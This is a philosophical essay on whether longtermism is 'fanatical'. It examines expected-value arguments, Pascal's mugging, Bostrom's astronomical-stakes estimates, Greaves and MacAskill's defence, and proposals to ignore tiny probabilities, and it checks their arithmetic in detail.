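# Longtermism and the charge of fanaticism: does the case for astronomical stakes rest on tiny probabilities?

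## Expected value, Pascal's mugging and Bostrom's astronomical numbers

Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. Like others before them, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who call their version strong longtermism, argue from the size of that future. It could hold so many people that even a very small improvement in its prospects would outweigh almost any benefit available today. Critics answer that swindlers argue the same way, by promising a reward so big that it no longer matters how unlikely it is. Decision theorists call the willingness to take such bets at any odds fanaticism. Whether longtermists are fanatical in this sense depends on a few calculations that multiply the value of an outcome by its probability.

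### Value times probability

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Kowalczyk gives an example in *Saving Fanaticism*. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can head for only one. The small island has one inhabitant, whom the captain is certain to save. The large island has four, but there is only a one-in-three chance that the sea around it will be calm enough to cross. The expected value is one life for the small island and 4 × 1/3, or one and a third lives, for the large one. Expected value theory ranks options by this number, so it favours the large island, even though the captain who goes there will probably save nobody.

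Ordinary caution can also mean making a sacrifice to guard against an unlikely harm. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, imagines Kayla, who has a cough that is very likely an allergy. She skips her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there and the cough might be COVID-19. Most people would say she chose well, even though she gave up something that matters, almost certainly for nothing.

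Applying this reasoning to the far future also requires a theory of what is valuable. Total utilitarians hold that we should bring about the greatest possible sum of well-being, so every additional happy life makes the world better, and a trillion such lives add a trillion times as much value as one. On this view, the worst thing about an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) is the number of future lives it could prevent.

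### The mugger's offer

Expected value reasoning runs into trouble when there is no upper limit on the stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is vastly larger than that.

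Yudkowsky argued that although people should find larger threats less believable, their belief may not fall fast enough to offset the larger stakes. He considered Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor on which a hypothesis loses probability as the shortest computer program describing it gets longer. A very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so adding another arrow barely lowers the probability of the mugger's claim but vastly increases the stakes. Yudkowsky was thinking about an artificial intelligence built to reason strictly in this way, which would lack the common sense to dismiss the mugger. He had no solution, and wrote that he would rather doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

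Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the threat into an offer. In its dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that the mugger would return ten times the money. When the mugger raises the promise to 2,000 times the money, Pascal lowers his estimate, since he doubts the man owns that much. The mugger then claims magical powers to deliver any finite amount of happiness, and asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). He loses the wallet because he fixed this probability before hearing the prize, so the mugger can name a prize large enough to outweigh it.

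The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would therefore break even. The mugger generously offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is 10¹⁸, and Pascal's expected gain is

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. Being more sceptical would not have helped him. If the wallet is worth *c* and his credence that the mugger will deliver is *p*, any promise larger than *c*/*p* has a higher expected value than keeping the money, and the mugger can always name a larger number. The mugger insists that his powers are finite, so the problem does not come from infinite value, though it might in Pascal's own wager on the existence of God, where the reward is eternal life.

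The mugging depends on two assumptions. First, Pascal values happy days without limit, so 2,000 are exactly twice as good as 1,000. If no outcome could be worth more than 10¹⁵ happy days, then at his stated credence the best possible promise would be worth a tenth of a day, and he would keep his wallet. Second, Pascal's credence stays the same as the promise grows. The topic page *Pascal's mugging* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good they can, describes a way to reject this second assumption. If the chance of anyone having the power to affect 10ⁿ people is about one in 10ⁿ, a bigger promise has no greater expected value.

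### What "fanaticism" means

In philosophy, fanaticism is the thesis that for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, that probability of some greater good is preferable. The term does not refer to a zealot's temperament. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* states formally that for every probability ε above zero and every finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* large enough that getting *V* with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. The probability and the sure good are fixed first and the prize is chosen afterwards, which is how the mugger proceeds.

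Kowalczyk points out that Bostrom originally used "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of an infinite good is better than any guaranteed finite good, whereas recent writers use it for comparisons in which both goods are finite.

Expected value theory implies fanaticism if value has no upper bound, but the reverse doesn't follow. Someone can also side with Kayla and the captain while rejecting fanaticism, because fanaticism applies to every probability, however small. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) illustrates how counterintuitive fanaticism is when probabilities are extremely small. Offered either a certain century of excellent life or a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of something better, with instant death otherwise, most of us would take the century, however good the alternative.

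### Astronomical waste

Bostrom had given longtermists their numbers in a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", six years before he wrote the dialogue. The waste in the title is the energy of starlight, which an advanced civilization could use to support worthwhile lives. The longer humanity takes to spread into space, the more of these lives are lost.

His estimate runs as follows. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros). With technology that scientists have outlined but nobody can yet build, each star could power computers performing 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. If computers can run minds like ours, the supercluster could sustain

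10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.

If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay forfeits 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so that is around 10²⁹ lives per second. Bostrom also gives a biological figure for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. Ten billion humans around each star would make 10²³ people, and each second of delay would then forfeit more than 10¹³ lives.

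Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speeding up technology, even if each second of delay loses at least ten trillion lives, because delay removes only a small part of a very long future, while extinction removes all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts just one billion, arriving 10 million years late loses one per cent of it, and so, in expectation, does a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of never arriving. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and no policy under discussion would cause a delay of more than decades. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Astronomical waste* makes the comparison over ten years. Delay might lose a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe loses a thousandth, a million times as much.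 The same page recommends using "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay and "astronomical stakes", on which longtermists base their argument, for what humanity would lose if the future failed altogether.

Bostrom wrote that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". The critic Émile Torres has quoted the line without its opening words about utilitarians, an omission that *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* criticizes. The omission matters, but less than the criticism suggests, because Bostrom also argued that many non-utilitarian views lead to the same conclusion, provided they add up value across people and don't discount it heavily over time.

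The one percentage point used so far is not a tiny probability. Tiny probabilities appear when someone reverses the reasoning and asks how small a reduction in risk would still be worth a given sacrifice. Russell does this with the biological estimate and finds that cutting existential risk by one part in 10²⁴ would be better than saving 100,000 people directly. The arithmetic is correct, since 10²³ people per century for a billion years makes 10³⁰ lives, and 10⁻²⁴ of that is a million. But anyone who made that choice would almost certainly have let 100,000 people die for nothing, and Russell says it "seems fanatical".

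The priority on safety also depends on who counts. On a "person-affecting" view, our duties are to those who exist now or will exist anyway, and failing to create someone wrongs nobody. Sudden extinction in 2003 would have taken an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of six billion people. Bostrom ranked that with world poverty and disease, as a very great evil that doesn't automatically take priority over the others. But he added that if there is even a one per cent chance that medicine will keep some people now alive going long enough to enjoy a future in space, those people have an enormous personal stake in it and need it to come soon. A total utilitarian should always give up speed for safety, but someone who counts only present people has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that many of them will die before that future arrives.

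Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation. He supposes that superintelligent AI would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it then gives people more expected years of life than never launching it, so long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 years is more than 40. If future generations are included, his 2003 result stands and very long delays can be worthwhile.

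### The sentence critics quote

The passage that did most to attach the word "fanatical" to longtermism is in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), published ten years after "Astronomical Waste". It begins with a modest estimate that Earth will see 10¹⁶ more lives if it stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. Bostrom correctly calculates that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 10⁸ lives, a hundred times a million.

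He then moves to the larger future of minds running on computers, which he puts at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length or more. Give this figure "a mere 1 per cent chance of being correct", he writes, and a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point is still worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. One billionth of one billionth is 10⁻¹⁸, and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction is 10⁻²⁰. The inputs give

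10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives,

but a hundred billion times a billion is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰. The stated answer is too small by a factor of ten billion. The version printed in the journal *Global Policy* has the same wording and the same mismatch, and the notes attached to the passage supply no missing factor. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum redid the sum in a thread titled *help me understand this expected value calculation* and also got 10³⁰. Bostrom's 10²⁰ would be correct for a risk reduction of 10⁻³⁰, which happens to be the figure Tarsney uses when he discusses the passage. Restoring a third "one billionth" to the sentence would nearly fix it, but not quite.

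The error makes Bostrom's case look weaker, so correcting it doesn't directly help his critics. Readers may still be uneasy that an error of ten orders of magnitude doesn't change the conclusion. The stakes are so large that almost any probability would support it.

Bostrom was more guarded than the quotation suggests. "One might consequently argue", he continues, that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. In a note, he warns that the treatment of extremely small chances remains unresolved, and cites his own dialogue about the mugger. Kowalczyk also cautions that Bostrom doesn't necessarily endorse the conclusion.

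### Two questions in one charge

Calling this reasoning fanatical combines two objections that need separate answers. One concerns the structure of the case. The only minuscule number in Bostrom's 2013 calculation is the reduction in risk, 10⁻²⁰, which he chose to dramatize the stakes, not to estimate what any real project achieves. He does not treat the danger itself as remote, and reports that people who have studied existential risk typically put the total for this century at 10 to 20 per cent. Tarsney compares the situation to voting, where the candidate has a fair chance of winning either way and one ballot shifts that chance very slightly. A small *difference* in probability is not the same as a small probability, though Tarsney suspects that anyone troubled by Pascal's mugging will find both equally troubling.

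The other accusation is that acting on tiny probabilities is a mistake, however large the prize. A longtermist could agree but reply that the case for longtermism doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, or could accept that it does and defend acting on them.

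## The defence: Greaves and MacAskill's case and their reply

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that refusing to act on tiny probabilities may lead to worse problems than acting on them, and that society's chances of improving the far future are not tiny anyway. They are sure of neither claim, and they call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

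### What strong longtermism claims

Greaves and MacAskill spend most of the paper on *axiological* strong longtermism, a claim about how good our options are. They apply it to the most important decisions people face today, which they take to be how a society or an individual spends money on doing good, and how an individual chooses a career. They claim that in these decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts about a century from now, and "good" means expected good, given the information available at the time of the decision.

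To get from a claim about what is best to a claim about what we ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill add a moral premise. It holds that we ought to choose something close to the best option when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the choice violates no serious moral constraint. Giving to one charity instead of another, for example, usually breaks no promise and costs the donor nothing extra. They think many people who reject utilitarianism could accept this premise.

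To support the claim about value, Greaves and MacAskill only need to find one far-future project that does much more good than the best neartermist option. Suppose a sum of money could save at most one life in the near future, but could do as much good in the far future as saving 1,000 lives, without harming anyone sooner. Any option within 10 per cent of the best must then be worth at least 900 lives, and at least 899 of those must come from the far future.

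Greaves and MacAskill choose insecticide-treated bednets, which prevent malaria, as the neartermist option. Using figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, they estimate that bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They concede that a more speculative project might do better, but it would have to do enormously better to change the result. They count only the near-future benefits of bednets, and think it unlikely that the best way to fight malaria now is also the best way to help people thousands of years from now.

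Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions fade with time. The exceptions, they argue, involve "persistent states", conditions that tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is one, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, whether the AI seized power itself or an authoritarian leader used it to make an ideology permanent. Such rule could last because software can copy itself and does not have to age. If we can make a better persistent state more likely than a worse one, the benefit lasts as long as the state does.

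The AI example also helps Greaves and MacAskill's case with readers who think nothing is lost when people are never born. A world under an AI ruler could have a huge population, so work on AI would affect how well those people live, even if it made no difference to how many there are.

### Lives saved per $100

The value of a change in probability depends on how many lives the future holds. Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number, all far below Bostrom's 10⁵². The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with ten billion lives per century. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same number by assuming a 0.1 per cent chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years.

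Their other estimates, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁴, allow for people settling space or for conscious computer programs. If people filled the solar system, it could hold 10²⁷ lives over its future. A one-in-a-billion chance of that is enough for 10¹⁸ expected lives, and a one-in-a-thousand chance for 10²⁴. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, since even a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the whole Milky Way would add 10³² expected lives. But they sympathise with readers who worry that a case built only on this estimate would be "driven purely by tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios", so they repeat the sums with smaller numbers. The 10¹⁴ estimate does not rely on a small chance of a vast future, so the only small probability left is the change in probability that the money brings about.

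The table shows the expected number of lives that $100 saves or adds.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The asteroid figures have the best evidence. An asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide has about a 1-in-150-million chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 1 per cent chance that such an impact would kill everyone, and that advance warning would let us cut that danger by a twentieth. On these assumptions, finding the remaining asteroids of this size would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 300 billion, at a cost of at most $1.2 billion.

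Greaves and MacAskill estimate the risk of extinction from pandemics over the next century at about 1 in 22,000, though the published estimates they draw on range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce this risk by 1%.

The AI figures come from two numbers. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, over the coming century, at 0.1 per cent. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying these gives a reduction in risk of

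0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

$1 billion is 10⁷ lots of $100, so each lot reduces the risk by 10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁷ = 10⁻¹². If there are 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ or 10¹⁴ future lives, each $100 saves a trillion, a million or 100 of them in expectation.

At 10¹⁴ future lives, the estimate that leaves out space settlement and digital minds, only AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets. Pandemic preparedness comes close, but asteroid detection falls far short. NASA's earlier asteroid survey did better, at 0.05 lives per $100, but it has already found most of the large asteroids. The version of the case that relies least on speculation about the future therefore depends entirely on AI safety, the project with the least evidence behind it.

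Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard data exist for the AI numbers. Their 0.1 per cent risk is deliberately cautious, since they report that experts tend to put it at 1 to 10 per cent, and the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5 per cent. Their estimate that $1 billion would remove 1 per cent of that risk is their own judgement. It could be much too high without changing their conclusion, because AI safety beats bednets by a factor of 4,000 even at 10¹⁴ future lives. Someone who accepts the 0.1 per cent risk would favour bednets only if they believed that $1 billion would remove less than one part in 400,000 of it.

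A bigger worry is that spending on AI safety could also make a catastrophe more likely, say by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner. The net reduction in risk could then be close to zero or negative. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think success no more likely than backfiring. That seems fair as a default, but it isn't evidence for any particular number.

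These inputs date from 2021, when, by Greaves and MacAskill's account, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation that made AI risk a key focus, and spent less than $30 million a year on it. AI has advanced so much since then that neither the risk nor the spending can be assumed to be the same in 2026. A higher risk would raise the AI figures in proportion, whereas more spending would tend to lower them, because donors who choose well fund the best projects first. Greaves and MacAskill say they don't know whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the most valuable long-term projects.

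Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included the case for strong longtermism in the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. In another chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, which concerns a small number of risks and decisions at current levels of spending. They leave open whether a more expansive form is true.

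### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill test their reasoning on a harder case. Suppose you can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one, and 1,000 people you could have saved will die. They grant that, intuitively, it is at least permissible to save the thousand.

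If so, perhaps we need a decision theory that isn't fanatical, and strong longtermism would fail under it. Greaves and MacAskill first reply that avoiding fanaticism seems to have consequences that are too hard to accept. They rely on Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2020), which builds a chain of trades from a sure thing to a gamble with a tiny probability of an enormous payoff.

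Here is a version of the chain. You start with the certainty of saving 1,000 lives. Someone then offers to multiply the prize by ten if you accept a 1 per cent cut in your chance of winning, which gives you a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000. That looks like an excellent trade. The next offer is a 98.01 per cent chance of saving 100,000, and it looks just as good. After 69 trades your chance is about one half. After about 2,750 it is

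0.99²⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion,

and the prize is 10²⁷⁵³ lives. If every trade made your position better, and if "better than" is transitive (meaning that when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then this gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Someone could continue the chain to reach any probability above zero, and the same reasoning would apply to any sure good. That is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness".

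To avoid it, you must either give up transitivity, which they mostly set aside, or be timid, which means that at some point you would refuse a very slightly lower chance of winning however much the prize grew. You can't avoid this by saying that a tenfold increase isn't enough, because the trader can offer a larger one.

Beckstead and Thomas have a clever argument that makes timidity look worse. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid person might say that a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number, however large, would be no better. Now suppose the raffle changes so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99 times in 100 and 999 people otherwise. This is surely an improvement, since at worst it saves one fewer person. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent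 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Each change looked like a clear improvement, yet the timid person has to say that the final raffle is no better than the first.

Timidity can also lead to bad choices when no probability is small. Suppose you are timid because you think the value of extra life has an upper limit, and ten billion happy years come very close to it. One coin toss offers ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second offers 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. You would have to prefer the first, giving up an even chance of a far longer life to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery.

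These are serious problems, but Beckstead and Thomas do not conclude that we should be fanatical. They find fanaticism implausible too, partly because a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however slight, to the certainty of any finite good. Their paper describes a paradox, and Greaves and MacAskill draw mainly on its objections to rejecting fanaticism.

The chain of trades also ends at a far larger prize than the gamble it is meant to defend. After 2,750 tenfold trades the prize is 10²⁷⁵³ lives, but Greaves and MacAskill's gamble offers only 10¹⁸. To get from 1,000 certain lives to that gamble in the same number of steps, each trade could increase the prize by only about 1.3 per cent in return for a 1 per cent cut in the chance of winning. Those trades are still slightly favourable in expectation, but someone could refuse them without being timid. Fanaticism implies that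 some prize would be worth pursuing at a one-in-a-trillion chance, but not that a quintillion lives is enough.

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism outright and argues for it without assuming expected value theory. Harris's *Summary* of the paper sets out one of the main arguments, which begins with someone who would never give up the certainty of saving 1,000 lives for a one-in-a-trillion chance of anything. If this person would give up something much smaller for such a chance, such as curing one headache, then their choice depends on the scale of the decision, and multiplying everything at stake by the same number can reverse it. That is odd if saving a life matters just as much when you have already saved others.

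If the person wouldn't give up even the headache cure, then they value a trivial but certain benefit above a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of people. But a 99 per cent chance of saving many people is obviously worth more than curing a headache. Somewhere between those two probabilities, there must be a point where a tiny difference in probability matters more than any difference in the size of the benefit. Near that point, the person would choose a chance of curing a headache over an almost identical chance of saving billions of lives, because the cure was very slightly more likely.

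The objections Wilkinson ranks as strongest concern events that nobody can affect. Suppose again that value has an upper limit. How much good an action does then depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so on how well people lived in ancient Egypt or how creatures are faring on some distant planet. It would be strange to have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. But if you rely on your best guess about the past instead, you might have to choose one charity even though you know you would prefer the other whatever you learned about Egypt.

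It still feels wrong to let 1,000 people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance. Wilkinson, Greaves and MacAskill reply that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Wilkinson cites experiments in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence that was wrong one time in 100 as on evidence that was wrong one time in a million. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This is good evidence that people neglect differences between small probabilities, and it should make anti-fanatics less confident. But the chain of trades also relies on intuitions about prizes too big for anyone to imagine, and it isn't clear why those intuitions deserve more trust.

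### Society's chances and a donor's

In their second reply, Greaves and MacAskill avoid the dispute about fanaticism by denying that the relevant probabilities are small enough for it to matter. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't generally consider it fanatical for a cyclist to wear a helmet. They estimate that a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety gets a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe, which is ten times the risk of death on either trip.

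This defence works for AI, but not for their other examples. At the costs they give, the $250 billion pandemic programme reduces the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 2.2 million, and asteroid detection reduces it by 1 in 300 billion. Both reductions are smaller than the one-in-a-million risk that people guard against on the road. The defence depends on two judgements about AI, as it does under the lowest estimate of future lives.

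The helmet comparison also leaves out cost. A helmet costs very little, whereas $1 billion spent on bednets would save 250,000 lives at the rate Greaves and MacAskill use. Wearing a helmet shows that people don't ignore one-in-a-million risks, but not that they would give up something so valuable to reduce one.

A longtermist can answer that preventing extinction would also save the people alive now. A 1-in-100,000 chance of saving eight billion people is worth 80,000 lives in expectation, which is still fewer than the bednets would save. But if the risk from AI is 5 per cent, as the median researcher in the survey thought, and $1 billion still eliminates a hundredth of that risk, the figure rises to four million. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the risk is spread over a century and many people alive today will die of other causes first. AI safety would then beat bednets without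 any appeal to astronomical stakes, though if the risk is 0.1 per cent, the case for it still depends on counting future generations.

Individual donors face much longer odds, and here Greaves and MacAskill concede more. They imagine a philanthropist who gives $10,000 to a cause where $10 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to the money, they write, the gift reduces the risk by one in ten billion. In fact these numbers give

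10⁻⁵ × (10⁴ ÷ 10¹⁰) = 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion.

Their answer would be right for the $1 billion they use elsewhere in the paper, so the $10 billion is probably a slip. Either way, they doubt that any everyday decisions rest on such a small probability and still seem sensible. Their closest example is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, but they admit that people may not wear one for that reason.

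They therefore allow that the probabilities may be "problematically small on the individual level, but not at the social level". But this position is hard to maintain. If 100,000 people each give $10,000, together they give $1 billion and produce the same 1-in-100,000 chance that a government would by spending that amount. An anti-fanatic who approves of the government's spending but not the donors' has to explain why splitting the cost makes it unreasonable. Greaves and MacAskill are inclined to trust the judgement about society and doubt the one about the donor, and they tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't defeat strong longtermism. But someone who trusts the judgement about the donor could use the same reasoning to conclude that the government shouldn't spend the money either.

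## The critics: longtermism as a mugging, and the proposal to ignore tiny probabilities

Some critics think a donor who accepts such long odds is like the victim in Bostrom's dialogue "Pascal's Mugging", who hands over his wallet for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) rewrites the dialogue so that the mugger has read the research on existential risk.

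### The mugger in the pub

A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. Like his ancestor, this Pascal maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on it. The stranger hands him papers by Bostrom and others. Pascal checks them online and accepts that if humanity survives, the Earth could hold another 10¹⁶ lives. The stranger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines but is £2 short on its electricity bill, and that if Pascal buys one more pint, the vaccine will be ready in time.

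Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, and the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance if it is. The pint is therefore worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity could survive this plague and still die out early from something else, which he thinks is 99 per cent likely. That reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life. The mugger converts this into 200 happy days, though at his own figure of 20,000 days per life it should be 2,000. Pascal buys the beer, since either figure is better than spending the £2 on bednets, which would save less than a thousandth of a life.

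Bostrom's mugger made up the prize, so his victim could answer that bigger promises are less believable. In the pub version, the size of the prize comes from published research, and the story involves germs, vaccines and an unpaid bill rather than magic. This Pascal can still dispute the probability, but to prefer bednets he would have to lower it from 1,000 in a quintillion to about seven in a quintillion, and nobody has an intuitive sense of the difference. He does have an advantage over Bostrom's victim, because this mugger can't raise the offer whenever Pascal becomes more sceptical.

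Kosonen notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) that Pascal would do better to give the money to people who work on existential risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, £2 for AI safety is more than 20 times as likely to save humanity as the pint. This gives Pascal a reason to refuse the mugger, but he would still be paying for a chance of about one in 40 trillion, which is what the critics find absurd.

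The mugger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem every day. Suppose he is choosing between two supermarkets, and the road to one passes a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the same shop's soothing blue packaging might calm a future leader who shops there, and he hopes that such stories cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because with so many lives at stake, the slightest remaining difference would matter more than the groceries and might even require him to commit murder.

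Greaves and MacAskill can avoid endorsing the murder, since their moral premise excludes serious wrongs. They can also say that an hour spent comparing supermarkets would be better spent on more promising work. That is a good practical reason not to compare them, but in giving it they concede that Pascal's choice of shop matters mainly because it might affect the risk of human extinction.

### Invented numbers

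Balfour's Pascal at least picks his own probabilities. Masrani (2020) complained that longtermists make theirs up. In a draft of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill imagined a donor called Shivani with $10,000 to give. They supposed that the world had a 1 per cent chance of coming under a single government within a century, that $1 billion of grants would then make the average future life 0.1 per cent better, and that this improvement had a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting. With 10¹⁵ future lives, the grants would do as much good as saving

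10¹⁵ × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁷ lives,

and Shivani's share would be 100. Her money would save about three people if she spent it on bednets.

Masrani objects that the calculation treats the three and the hundred alike, even though the three comes from careful measurement and the hundred is made up. With no data to constrain the inputs, a longtermist can adjust them until the calculation favors the far future. Anyone else could then invent "super x-risks" with even higher stakes and use the same method to claim the longtermist's funding.

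Changing the inputs does not reverse the conclusion quite as easily as Masrani suggests. Masrani says that Shivani could have stayed with bednets if the draft had assumed ten trillion future lives. This is true for the grants for better world government, whose estimated value would fall to one life, but the estimate for AI safety would fall only from 100,000 lives to 1,000.

The best reply to Masrani is that nobody can avoid guessing. A donor who chooses bednets because the AI figures are guesswork is in effect guessing that the right figure is close to zero. Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, shared Masrani's worry about utopian thinking but rejected the objection to expected utility.

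Masrani also argued that the future has no expected value, because there are infinitely many possible futures and no privileged way to count them. If infinitely many black and white balls are lined up in one order, half of them seem to be black, but in another order two thirds do. But the same argument would rule out assigning probabilities to the roll of a die, which can tumble through the air in infinitely many ways. We sort those ways into six results, and longtermists can likewise sort futures into those where humanity dies out this century and those where it doesn't. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani maintained that even if the expected value exists, equating made-up numbers with real data is a mistake.

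A later essay with the same title as Masrani's post, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, makes a version of the complaint that is harder to answer, because its author accepts expected value theory. An investor who believes that Indian shares will beat every other market may still do better by holding a bit of everything, since hardly anyone can predict markets. Similarly, when a rough estimate makes one project look thousands of times better than the rest, the most likely explanation is an error in the estimate. The author also calculates that, if the future holds 10²⁴ lives, strong longtermists would be willing to spend the entire GDP of the United States to reduce existential risk by one part in 200 trillion.

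### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Probability discounting means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in 1714 to deal with the St. Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The game has infinite expected value, though players usually win very little. Monton revives the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who maximise expected utility in such cases will very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* adds that we sometimes have good epistemic reasons to round tiny probabilities down to zero.

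The choice of threshold is partly a matter of taste. Kosonen reports that the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's risk of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row as impossible. He thinks others may reasonably choose differently.

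The table applies these thresholds to the muggers' offers and to Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for AI safety.

| Possibility | Probability | Monton | Condorcet | Buffon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| The pint saves humanity | 1 in 1 quadrillion | count | ignore | ignore |
| $10,000 for AI safety averts catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion | count | ignore | ignore |
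| $1 billion for AI safety averts catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | count | count | ignore |

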